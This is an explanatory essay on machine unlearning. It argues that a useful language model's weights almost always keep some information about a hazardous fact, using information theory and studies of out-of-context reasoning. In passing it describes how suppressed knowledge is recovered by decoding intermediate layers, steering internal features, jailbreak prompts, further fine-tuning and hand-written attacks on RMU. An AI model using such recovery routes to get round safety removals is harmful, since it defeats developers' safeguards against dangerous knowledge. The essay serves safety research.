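# Why no useful AI model can be shown to carry zero information about a hazardous fact

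## What does it mean to say that a model contains no information about a fact?

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program predicts text well. The text comes mostly from the web and includes dangerous material, so a model trained on it may be able to help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. Developers want the model to lack the dangerous knowledge but keep the rest. *Unlearning* usually means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge, or no longer shows the influence of specified training data.

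One strict standard for success comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded. By this standard, a fact is absent from a model when the weights share no information with it, so that no observer, however powerful, could learn anything about the fact by studying them. A useful model trained on ordinary data is very unlikely to meet this standard. People who say that a model "does not know" something often mean something weaker. They may mean that the model does not output the fact, or that the developer removed the documents containing it from the training data, but in either case the weights can still carry the information.

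Stopping a model from stating a fact is easier than removing the fact from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. If its owner deletes the output for the digit 9, the network labels every image of a 9 as some digit from 0 to 8, but the layers underneath may still separate nines from everything else. The same thing happens in language models. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, applied several unlearning methods to a model and then trained small decoders to read answers from its intermediate layers. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model answered 2004 after one of the methods, but a decoder attached three layers below the top gave the correct answer, 2005. This example is weak evidence because a nearby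 year is a good guess, but the decoders also recovered a substantial share of held-out answers on three standard benchmarks. For image classifiers, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most of 12 unlearning methods left the "forgotten" classes recoverable by steering the network's internal features.

Deleting documents fails in a different way, because a model can infer facts from the data that remain. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who removes one person's records and trains a new model from scratch on data that still cover many similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model infers something sensitive about that person's health without any trace of the deleted records.

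Which of these matters depends on the purpose. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, suggests that data-protection law may require real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppressing outputs. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) argues that dangerous knowledge needs real removal too, because users can undo suppression with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or a little further training.

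### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Let F stand for the target fact, treated as a random variable over its possible answers, and W for the weights. The *entropy* of F measures an observer's uncertainty about it in bits:

H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f),

where the sum runs over the possible answers f. As an illustration, if F is a year and two years are equally likely, H(F) is 1 bit; if four are equally likely, it is 2 bits.

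*Conditional entropy*, H(F|W), is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen the weights. If the weights always leave the observer 90 percent sure of one of the two years, and this confidence is justified, then H(F|W) is about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which seeing W reduces uncertainty about F:

I(W;F) = H(F) − H(F|W).

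In the illustration, it comes to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The observer in this definition has no limits on computation, so she works out the exact probability of each answer given the weights, however long that takes.

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem about what can happen to that information afterwards. If someone computes a quantity Z from W alone, with or without some unrelated randomness, then

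I(Z;F) ≤ I(W;F).

No processing of the weights can create information about F that was not in them. In the illustration, let Z be the year that the weights favour, but swapped at random for the other year one time in ten. Z is right 82 percent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits of information about F, down from 0.53 before the swapping.

The inequality holds in only one direction, so an uninformative output is not evidence that the weights are uninformative. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a similar gap, between the information in a model's output and in its internal state, can be arbitrarily large. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into one score for each possible next word or word fragment, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If sensitive content lies along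 a direction of the internal vector that shifts every score equally, the output therefore carries zero information about that content, however much the internal vector carries. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise along that direction, independent of the content, but the cancellation does not depend on this assumption.

### The zero-information definition

The zero-information definition counts knowledge of F as absent from a model when I(W;F) = 0.

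An equivalent statement is easier to picture. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, write mutual information as an average: for each thing the observer might see, take the divergence between her probabilities before and after seeing it, then average over what she might see. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. An average of such numbers can be zero only if every one of them is. So I(W;F) = 0 holds exactly when

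P(F = f | W = w) = P(F = f)

for every answer f and every set of weights w that training had some chance of producing. The observer studies the weights for as long as she likes and ends with the probabilities she started with.

By Bayes' rule, if the weights do not shift the probabilities of the answers, then the answer does not shift the probabilities of the weights. Deeb and Roger use the second form. They say unlearning has removed the information about a question if the weights afterwards would not have been predictably different had the answer been different. They write the answer as a random variable Y, the original weights as θ and the unlearning procedure as U, and require I(U(θ), Y) = 0. This is the same definition, with W = U(θ) and F = Y.

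Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, the true year, or in 1949. An observer who considers both years equally likely before seeing the model has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the weights reveal the year, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If training and unlearning would have led to the same distribution of weights had the WHO been founded in 1949, the observer still considers both years equally likely after inspecting the weights, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

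The word "predictably" matters because two training runs on identical text give different weights. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. The definition allows such chance differences and rules out only those that depend on the answer.

Under this definition, how much information a model carries doesn't depend on whether it answers correctly. Suppose a developer flips a coin, trains the model to state confidently whichever of the two years the coin picks, and somehow leaves no other trace of the true year. The model is right half the time but carries zero bits. Now suppose the developer trains the model always to give the wrong year. The model fails every test of its knowledge, but it carries a full bit, because anyone who knows the method can get the right answer by choosing the other year. One method that Deeb and Roger examined comes close to this. It trains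 the model on every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question, so an observer who knows the method can look for the missing option.

### Where the probabilities come from

The WHO's founding date of 1948 is not random, and neither is a finished model, which is one particular list of numbers. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that information is ordinarily a relation between random variables, whereas there is only one set of weights. Achille and colleagues add that nobody can compute the Shannon information in the weights from a single dataset.

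To apply the definition, someone has to specify how the world might have been. This requires three distributions: the probability of each possible answer, P(f); the probability of the training data d given each answer, P(d|f); and the probability that training on d produces the weights w, P(w|d). Their product is the joint distribution of fact, data and weights, which determines the mutual information. A developer with enough money could estimate P(w|d) by training many times on the same data, but she has to stipulate the other two because they describe worlds that do not exist.

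Whether a model contains zero information about a fact does not depend on the stipulated probabilities of the answers, P(f), as long as every answer has some probability. If the weights have the same distribution whichever answer is true, seeing them doesn't change an observer's beliefs, whether she began at fifty-fifty or at ninety-ten. P(f) does affect how many bits she could learn, which is at most 0.47 for the ninety-ten observer. An observer who is already certain of the answer has zero entropy, so every model counts as containing no information for her, including one that recites the founding date on request. The definition is therefore useful only when applied to an observer who doesn't yet know the fact.

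The choice of P(d|f), however, can reverse the verdict. Suppose a developer removes from the training text every sentence that states when the WHO was founded, but keeps a news report about its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in 1998. One analyst imagines an alternative world in which the WHO was founded in 1949 but everything else, including the report, is the same. Both worlds then produce the same training text, so the mutual information is zero. Another analyst assumes that an organisation founded in 1949 would have celebrated in 1999. The two worlds then produce different texts, and the same weights may carry up to one bit about the founding date. The second analyst's assumption is plainly more believable, but for most facts nobody can say how much of what people wrote would have changed if the fact had been different.

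General knowledge causes a further complication because it carries some information about specific facts. Someone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago. As an illustration, suppose the founding year is equally likely to be any of 1,024 years, which makes 10 bits of uncertainty. Weights that reflect only the kind of organisation the WHO is, and the period such organisations belong to, might narrow the field to 64 years. They would then carry 4 bits about the founding year without containing the date in any sense that a developer had in mind. Deeb and Roger therefore apply the formalisation only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as the choice between two adjacent years. For their own tests, they also looked for facts that nobody could realistically infer from one another or from the rest of the training data. They state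 that their approach does not cover capabilities such as programming, where no such separation is available.

This restriction is sensible, but it means that Deeb and Roger's definition, as stated, does not cover dangerous procedures. A date is about as isolated as a piece of knowledge can be, while a dangerous procedure has many more connections to the rest of what a model learns.

### What the definition offers, and what others have done with it

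The zero-information definition is useful because it covers every attack without having to list them. Testing a model by trying to extract the fact can show that the fact is there but not that it is gone, because the next attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous prompts. It withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with attacks written by hand. By the data-processing inequality, whatever an attacker computes from the weights carries at most I(W;F) bits about the fact, whether the attacker uses prompting, further training on unrelated text or a technique nobody has thought of yet. If I(W;F) is zero, the attacker can do no better than guess without the model.

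Golatkar and colleagues had the same motive in 2019. They let the attacker apply any "readout function" to the weights and proved that a bound at the level of the weights holds for every such function, so they did not need to know which one the attacker would choose. They assumed that the attacker has the weights because it was unclear how much someone could recover from inputs and outputs alone.

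Other researchers have applied the zero condition to different objects. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use it for feature unlearning. In one of their examples, a recruiting model still favoured men after explicit mentions of gender were deleted from the applications, because other details, such as attendance at an all-women college, revealed it. They require that no observer be able to infer anything about the feature from the model's outputs beyond prior knowledge, and formalise this as independence between output and feature, or equivalently zero mutual information. In training, they add the mutual information to the objective as a penalty, with a coefficient that sets how much usefulness the developer will give up to reduce it. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) requires zero mutual information between a network's internal representation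 and the data to forget, but minimises an upper bound on it because the mutual information itself is intractable.

These papers use the same formula as Deeb and Roger, but the randomness has a different source. In the recruiting example, the feature varies from one applicant to the next, and the developer can observe thousands of them. The sensitive variable in the theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues likewise varies from one prompt to the next. These distributions exist in the data, whereas the distribution over founding years of the WHO does not. This makes the condition on F closer to what a developer wants to know about a single hazardous fact, but also much harder to connect with anything she can observe. Success at feature unlearning is therefore no evidence that a developer could meet the zero-information definition for a fact.

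A data-deletion guarantee is different, although it often goes by the same name. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical version: the probability of ending up with any particular weights after unlearning must be close (within a factor e^ε and a margin δ) to the probability under a procedure that never had access to the deleted examples. Training a new model from scratch on the remaining data meets this perfectly, with both tolerances at zero, but nothing in the guarantee limits what the retrained model contains. In the anniversary illustration, a developer who deletes the founding announcement and retrains satisfies the guarantee perfectly, yet anyone might still work out 1948 from the model. Golatkar and colleagues say that their own standard concerns only the *additional* information that the weights give about the deleted data,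 beyond what the retained data imply; from a collection of faces, one can infer that the deleted faces probably had two eyes. A model might also violate the guarantee by retaining some stylistic trace of a deleted document, while carrying no information about the hazardous fact that the document contained. Deletion is therefore the right guarantee for a person who wants her records out of a system, but it does not show a developer whether a fact is gone from a model.

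On its own, the zero-information definition is easy to satisfy. Golatkar and colleagues note that a procedure that always outputs the same constant weights trivially passes their test, and that adding enough random noise to the weights achieves total forgetting in the limit but leaves the model useless. Constant weights and pure noise also satisfy I(W;F) = 0, because they are independent of everything. Xu and Strohmer therefore pair their condition with a limit on lost performance, which excludes models that forget by becoming useless. A language model developer likewise wants weights that are independent of F but still reflect much of the world in which F has its answer.

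## Why does a model trained only on harmless data still carry information about hazardous facts?

A useful model carries information about F if the facts that make it useful are statistically correlated with F. Suppose a developer trains a model only on benign data, none of which states F. The model still learns to answer ordinary questions, and the true answer to one of them, B, is correlated with F. Anyone who reads the model's answer to that question learns a little about F, so the weights must contain some information about F.

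### A useful answer sets a lower bound

Let D be the training data and A the model's answer to the benign question. If F had been different, the world would have produced somewhat different text, so D depends on F. Training computes W from D, with some chance that has nothing to do with F. The model then computes A from W and the wording of the question. The data-processing inequality applies at both steps:

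I(A;F) ≤ I(W;F) ≤ I(D;F).

If one of the model's answers carries information about F, the left-hand side implies that I(W;F) is greater than zero. The right-hand side implies that this information came from the benign data, because training cannot add information about F.

The answer is informative about F only if B is correlated with F and the model would tend to answer differently if B were different. A model that replies "yes" to every question is right about many things, but its replies carry no information about any of them. A useful model's answers do depend on the facts, because the model learns from text that would have been different if the facts had been different.

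For example, suppose F is a yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely. B agrees with F 90 percent of the time, and the model is right about B 95 percent of the time, with mistakes that are unrelated to F. The model's answer agrees with F if B agrees with F and the model is right about B (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855), or if B disagrees with F and the model is wrong about B (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). The answer therefore agrees with F 86 percent of the time. Seeing it reduces an observer's uncertainty about F from 1 bit to about 0.58 bits, so the answer carries about 0.42 bits of information about F, and I(W;F) is at least that.

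For yes-or-no facts like these, the edge is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. B has an edge of 0.8 on F, the model has an edge of 0.9 on B, and the answer's edge on F is their product, 0.72 (that is, 0.86 − 0.14). The product is zero only if one of the two edges is zero. If B agreed with F just 51 percent of the time and the model were right about B just 60 percent of the time, the answer would still agree with F 50.2 percent of the time and carry about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. That model would not meet the zero-information definition, whether or not so small a leak is worth worrying about.

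The rule assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to F. In a few special cases, mistakes that depend on F could exactly cancel the correlation and leave zero information, but ordinary training does nothing to produce such cases. A critic can also dispute the 90 percent figure, which comes from an assumed distribution over ways the world might have been. But to defend the claim of zero information, they would have to argue that the agreement is exactly 50 percent and that every other benign answer the model can give is also uninformative, alone and in combination.

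A model trained only on old text can illustrate this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights whose initial training used only English text published before 1930. That text cannot report who won the first football World Cup, which took place in July 1930. However, newspapers had covered Uruguay's victories in the 1924 and 1928 Olympic football tournaments. If Talkie can name those champions, someone who reads its answers has good reason to think it more likely that Uruguay also won the World Cup, as it did. Talkie's weights would then carry information about the World Cup result even though no text in its initial training reported it.

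Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date can illustrate the argument, but they are a weak test of it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) examines several such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and reports that descriptions of events become harder to predict from around each model's cutoff date. This is expected once direct evidence runs out, but an average over many events cannot show that a model has zero information about a particular one. A correct answer about a later event would also be weak evidence that the model inferred it from older text, because modern text may have leaked into the training data.

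*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar leak from prompts, in which a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its prompt but its harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret.

### Many weak hints can be worth more than one strong one

A developer who worries about B could remove it from the training data, though this would make the model somewhat less useful. Removal works less well when many harmless facts each carry a little of the information.

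A second example keeps F as before but replaces B with 101 benign indicators, each of which agrees with F 60 percent of the time. Given F, the indicators are independent. One indicator carries about 0.03 bits, so an observer who knew only that one would still be close to fifty-fifty about F. But a majority vote over all 101 is right about 98 percent of the time and carries about 0.85 bits. If the model is right about each indicator 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over its answers is still right about 97 percent of the time.

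A filter that checks one document at a time has little basis for removing any of these indicators. Removing some at random doesn't help much either. With 51 indicators left, the vote is right about 93 percent of the time, and with 11 left, about 75 percent.

This result depends heavily on the indicators being independent. If all 101 came from one newspaper report, they would be worth a single hint, and the vote would be right only 60 percent of the time. Real hints are presumably partly independent, and nobody knows how independent they are for a given hazardous fact.

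Harmless data in dangerous fields probably contains plenty of hints about hazardous facts, because harmless and harmful work draw on the same knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where defensive analysis shares its foundations with automated attacks, and argues that language models represent the two similarly in their early and middle layers. One of the paper's methods edits the weights only along directions that the model barely uses for matched benign questions. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 99.6 percent or higher, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where guessing gives 25 percent, fell only from 41.1 to 39.1 percent in one model and from 38.4 to 31.5 percent in another.

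This result is consistent with much of the hazardous knowledge being stored in the same place as the benign knowledge, but it may only mean that the edit was weak. Training the model further under the same restriction reduced compliance with hazardous requests much more, from 22.5 to 3.9 percent in one case. But compliance describes the model's outputs, and neither experiment measures how many bits a particular F shares with a particular B.

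### A retrained model fails the definition too

The derivation does not depend on whether the developer ever held a hazardous document, so a model trained from scratch without any such documents also fails the zero-information definition. In the first illustration, if the retrained model answers the question about B as accurately as before, its weights still carry at least 0.42 bits about F.

Researchers often treat a model that never saw the unwanted data as the target for unlearning. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, with each pair showing a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. They compared four unlearning methods with a reference model fine-tuned only on the harmless texts. The methods fell well short of the reference at suppressing harmful uses while keeping harmless ones. Matching the reference would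 be a good result, but it would not justify a claim of zero information, because the reference started from a general-purpose model that may have met similar harmful material in its original training.

Filtering alone leaves a model easier to teach the missing subject than it has to be. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of a training corpus and, for some models, also interleaved ordinary training with steps that suppress medical knowledge. It then trained the models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model does. Among models with one billion weights, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much of this text as the model that had only been through filtering. But suppression may make medical knowledge harder to reach without reducing the information that an observer with unlimited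 resources could extract from the weights. If the suppression steps themselves use medical text, they may even add information.

Filtered data may also still contain direct statements of what the developer meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French because a few of its supposedly English training documents contained short French passages. Missed passages can often also explain why a model carries information that its developer thought she had removed, so testing whether models can infer unstated facts requires data carefully constructed to exclude direct statements of those facts.

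### Do models put the hints together themselves?

In both illustrations, the observer combines the model's answers herself. She knows which benign questions bear on F and how to weigh the answers. If the model can do this itself, a user only has to ask it about F.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" to describe a language model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the text in its context. The reasoning may happen during training or inside the network as it computes its answer. Evans notes that researchers often don't know for sure whether a model reasoned or memorised, so they look for examples it is very unlikely to have memorised.

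In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) opened up the question of whether a model could use scattered hints to infer dangerous knowledge that a developer had censored from its training data. They fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each revealed a little about a hidden fact but never stated it. Four of their five tasks used meaningless labels such as "City 50337", and the fifth used no label.

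| Task | What the model trained on | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a numbered city to known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but a clear trace of the bias |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Defined most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
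| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they are | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each variable | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

The hidden cities in the Locations task were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and added noise so that the distances would not match figures the model had memorised. After about 5,000 examples per city, GPT-3.5 could also answer questions about a numbered city that were unrelated to distance. When asked about the city's food, it put 57 percent probability on the right dish, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The researchers compared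 its answers with those it gave about the other numbered cities, to check that it was not just naming famous cities. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity Learning when they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the inference happened during training.

The model failed to name the right city 44 percent of the time, but that doesn't mean its weights lacked the information. It predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. To identify the city, an observer can ask for several distances and draw circles on a map.

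The Coins task is the closest experimental counterpart to the 101 indicators. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. One flip gives about 0.01 bits of information about which bias the coin has, and Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 percent coin. By comparing these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The hidden bias had made the weights predictably different, so the models did not meet the definition of zero information, even though they could not reliably state the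 bias.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Performance varied a lot between runs and prompts, especially for complex structures, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake. That conclusion is now old, and Evans notes that recent models are much better than GPT-3 at the related skill of chaining facts internally. Difficulty still matters, because Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* that performance changed with the complexity of the task even for simple relations such as "a is less than b".

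In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied whether models can infer the best explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of these behaviours. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies displayed one of the behaviours, and asked for its name. After German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it saw no conversation. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words that begin with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

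In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned the vowel habit faster if it had first been trained on the descriptions. It took four rounds of training to reach the level that a copy without that earlier training reached in seven. Its tendency to call itself Axolotl rose at first but later fell below its starting level, and Imran and colleagues leave open whether this counts against their explanation. Their study supports the argument about hazardous facts less directly than the city experiment does, because the training text stated every description outright and the model only had to infer which one applied.

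Some of these results may have a simpler explanation than reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many published cases fine-tuning essentially adds one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, whatever the input, and that this vector steers the model towards a general concept. The weights still carry information about the hidden concept, because the vector points towards it, and this information may be easier to read than a chain of reasoning would be.

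A later study, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), comes closer to ordinary training, although it concerns grammar rather than facts. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the sentences that exemplify it directly. They then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the greatest estimated influence on the model's learning of the phenomenon, and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed a matched random group, for every phenomenon and in all five reference models. The models had apparently learned part of the grammar from sentences that do not display it, unless the hand-written filtering rules had missed some direct examples.

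None of these experiments shows that a model trained on filtered data would work out a real hazardous fact. The facts were harmless and mostly artificial, and in the city experiment, the model saw thousands of examples that all related to a handful of hidden facts. In real training data, hints are scattered among vast amounts of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make the inference harder, but that the greater variety of the data might help. The experiments do establish that language models can sometimes state a fact that no training document contained, so removing every document that contains a fact cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be unable to state it. The lower bound on I(W;F) does not depend on how often models do this, because the observer in the definition can combine the hints herself.

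### Correlation is not knowledge

An obvious objection is that most of this information is not knowledge. Someone who knows that Uruguay won two Olympic tournaments has grounds to guess who won the World Cup, but doesn't know who did. Similarly, people wouldn't ordinarily say that a model knows F because it can answer a harmless question whose answer agrees with F 90 percent of the time. Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge have never meant to remove every ground for a guess, and anyone could have found B in an encyclopedia.

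The objection is sound, but it applies to the zero-information definition. I(W;F) depends only on how the weights W and the fact F vary together across possible states of the world, regardless of how the weights came to depend on F.

Suppose one model has learned B from ordinary text, as before, and its answer agrees with F 86 percent of the time. A second model was trained on a carelessly written leaked memo that claims to state F outright. It repeats the memo when asked about F, and such memos are right only 86 percent of the time. If neither model's weights carry any information about F beyond these answers, I(W;F) is about 0.42 bits for both, although only the second has learned the kind of thing the developer wanted to keep out.

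Allowing a model to carry a certain number of bits about F would not separate the two cases. The model that knows the 101 benign indicators has read nothing about F, but it carries at least twice as much information about F as the model with the memo. Any limit low enough to exclude the model with the memo would therefore exclude both.

Another possible fix is to count only the information about F that the weights carry beyond what the benign data D already imply, written I(W;F|D). This resembles the standard that Golatkar and colleagues set for deleted data. A retrained model always passes, because its weights depend only on D and on randomness unrelated to F. But the model that has learned the 101 indicators also passes, even though its answers reveal F 98 percent of the time. The standard is therefore too lenient for a developer who worries about what people can do with the model.

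The 101 indicators also show that the objection has limits. A conclusion that is right 98 percent of the time is good enough for many purposes, and a person who had reached it could reasonably claim to know F. Unlike a model that recites F on request, though, this one still requires somebody to work out which 101 questions matter and combine the answers. Mutual information leaves that work out because its definition assumes an observer who already knows how everything is correlated and has unlimited computing power.

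## Is zero information strictly impossible, and would a small leak do?

A model's useful answers leak information about F unless the correlations cancel exactly. Ordinary training does nothing to make them cancel, but a developer might try to. Information theorists working on privacy have studied a closely related problem and worked out exactly when it has a solution.

### Sharing data without any leak

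Suppose someone holds a private variable X and wants to share data Y, which is correlated with X. She first runs a procedure, possibly a random one, that turns Y into a release U. She wants U to be independent of X, so that nobody can learn anything about X from U, but also to depend on Y, because otherwise U would be useless. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, call this perfect privacy. For a language model, X is the target fact, Y is the training data and U is the weights.

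The test for perfect privacy uses a table with one column for each possible value of Y. Each column lists the probabilities of the private answers, X, given that value of Y. Perfect privacy is possible exactly when this table, treated as a matrix, has a non-trivial null space. This means that some values of Y can become more likely and others less likely without changing the probabilities of X. A release can then reveal such a shift, which tells people something about Y but nothing about X. According to *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015), Berger and Yeung had already proved this condition in a completely different context.

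For example, suppose Y is low, medium or high, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. X is a yes-or-no fact, and the probability of yes is 20 percent when Y is low, 50 percent when it is medium and 80 percent when it is high. The release reveals only whether Y is medium. If it is, the probability of yes is 50 percent. If it isn't, Y is equally likely to be low or high, so the probability is the average of 20 and 80 percent, which is also 50. The observer learns 1 of the 1.5 bits in Y and nothing about X.

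This trick needs Y to have at least three possible values. With two, any change in their probabilities also changes the probabilities of X, unless X and Y are independent. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) therefore finds that a yes-or-no Y allows either full release or none. If Y has more possible values than X, the table is a matrix with more columns than rows, so it always has a non-trivial null space.

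Rassouli and Gündüz give an example in which X has two values and Y has four. The probability that X = 1 is 30, 80, 50 or 40 percent, depending on Y, and 46.25 percent overall. The best release has three possible values:

| Release | How often it occurs | What the observer then believes about Y | Probability that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 69.8% | 67.5% first value, 32.5% second value | 46.25% |
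| u₂ | 15.4% | 18.75% first value, 81.25% third value | 46.25% |
| u₃ | 14.8% | 15.6% second value, 84.4% fourth value | 46.25% |

For u₁, for instance, the last column is 0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625. Whichever release the observer sees, her beliefs about X stay where they were, but her beliefs about Y change a lot. Rassouli and Gündüz report that the release carries 0.9063 of the 1.75 bits in Y. (The probabilities they print give about 0.915, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

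Perfect privacy is impossible for correlated Gaussian variables, however weak the correlation, if the procedure sees only Y. For each value of Y, X follows a bell curve whose centre depends on that value. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that different distributions over Y always give different mixtures of these bell curves.

The result changes if the procedure also has access to X. It can then subtract the part of Y that X predicts and release the remainder, which is independent of X. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder carries 1 bit about Y. A procedure with access to both variables can always release some information about Y without revealing anything about X, even outside the Gaussian case, if both variables have finitely many values and X does not completely determine Y.

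### What a model with zero information would get wrong

These results mean that zero information does not strictly rule out usefulness. A training corpus has far more possible values than a yes-or-no fact, so a model could always learn something from the corpus without learning anything about F. But users may not want what it learns. In the illustration with low, medium and high, the release doesn't help a user who wants to know whether Y is high or low.

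We can calculate how accurate a model with zero information about F could be on a particular benign question. In the earlier illustration, F is a yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely, and the true answer to a benign question, B, agrees with F 90 percent of the time. If the model carries no information about F, it answers yes to the benign question with some probability p that is the same whether F is yes or no. When F is yes, B is yes 90 percent of the time, so the model is wrong about B at least |0.9 − p| of the time. When F is no, B is yes 10 percent of the time, so the model is wrong at least |0.1 − p| of the time. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any p. Since F is equally likely to be yes or no, the model's overall error rate is their average, which is at least 0.4.

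A model with zero information about F can therefore be right about B at most 60 percent of the time, no matter how its developer trained it. The model in the earlier illustration was right 95 percent of the time.

Even 60 percent requires mistakes that depend on F. If F is yes, the developer has to make the model change some correct yes answers to no, and if F is no, she has to make it do the opposite.

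A model with zero information about F loses less accuracy when a hint is weaker. If B agreed with F only 51 percent of the time, the model could be right about B up to 99 percent of the time. But across the 101 indicators described earlier, each of which agrees with F 60 percent of the time, it would have to get at least ten wrong on average.

So a developer could in principle give up some accuracy to reach zero information. In practice she could rarely do this, and even more rarely show that she had succeeded, for several reasons.

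One is that she needs the exact joint distribution of the private variable and the data, which Rassouli and Gündüz assume is known. In the illustration with low, medium and high, suppose the answer to X is yes 51 percent of the time when Y is medium, rather than 50 percent. The same release then leaks about 0.00007 bits, which is tiny but not zero. For a hazardous fact, analysts would have to stipulate the joint distribution and get every probability exactly right.

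Another problem is that a hazardous subject consists of many facts. If X stands for the answers to k yes-or-no questions, it can have up to 2^k values, and the release must leave the probability of each value unchanged. Twenty questions give about a million combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible training corpora is even larger, so some release meets all these conditions, but each extra condition can rule out something the model might otherwise have learned.

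A theoretical result in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) looks more encouraging. The paper breaks the dependence between two variables into a list of components. When the data have no more possible values than the private variable, perfect privacy is possible exactly when the smallest component is zero. The paper shows that with many independent samples, the smallest component shrinks exponentially, which improves the trade-off between usefulness and privacy.

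However, each of their samples has its own private value, as each applicant did in the recruiting example, whereas all the documents that hint at F hint at the same answer. More such documents make F easier to infer, as the 101 indicators did.

### Counting the cost in bits

Research on concept erasure asks how much of a dataset can survive if a concept such as gender must disappear from it completely. The data are usually lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or texts. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit. In the notation used above, with X as the erased concept, Y as the original data and U as what remains, it is

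I(U;Y) ≤ H(Y|X).

What remains cannot carry more information about the data than the entropy the data have once the concept is known. The proof is short. The eraser sees only Y, so the information U carries about Y splits into two parts:

I(U;Y) = I(U;X) + I(U;Y|X).

Perfect erasure makes I(U;X) zero, and I(U;Y|X) cannot exceed H(Y|X).

The paper makes five assumptions. The eraser takes the data as input, but not the concept. The data have finitely many possible values, and so does the concept. Each value of the data occurs with only one value of the concept, so the data fully determine the concept. The data have more possible values than the concept.

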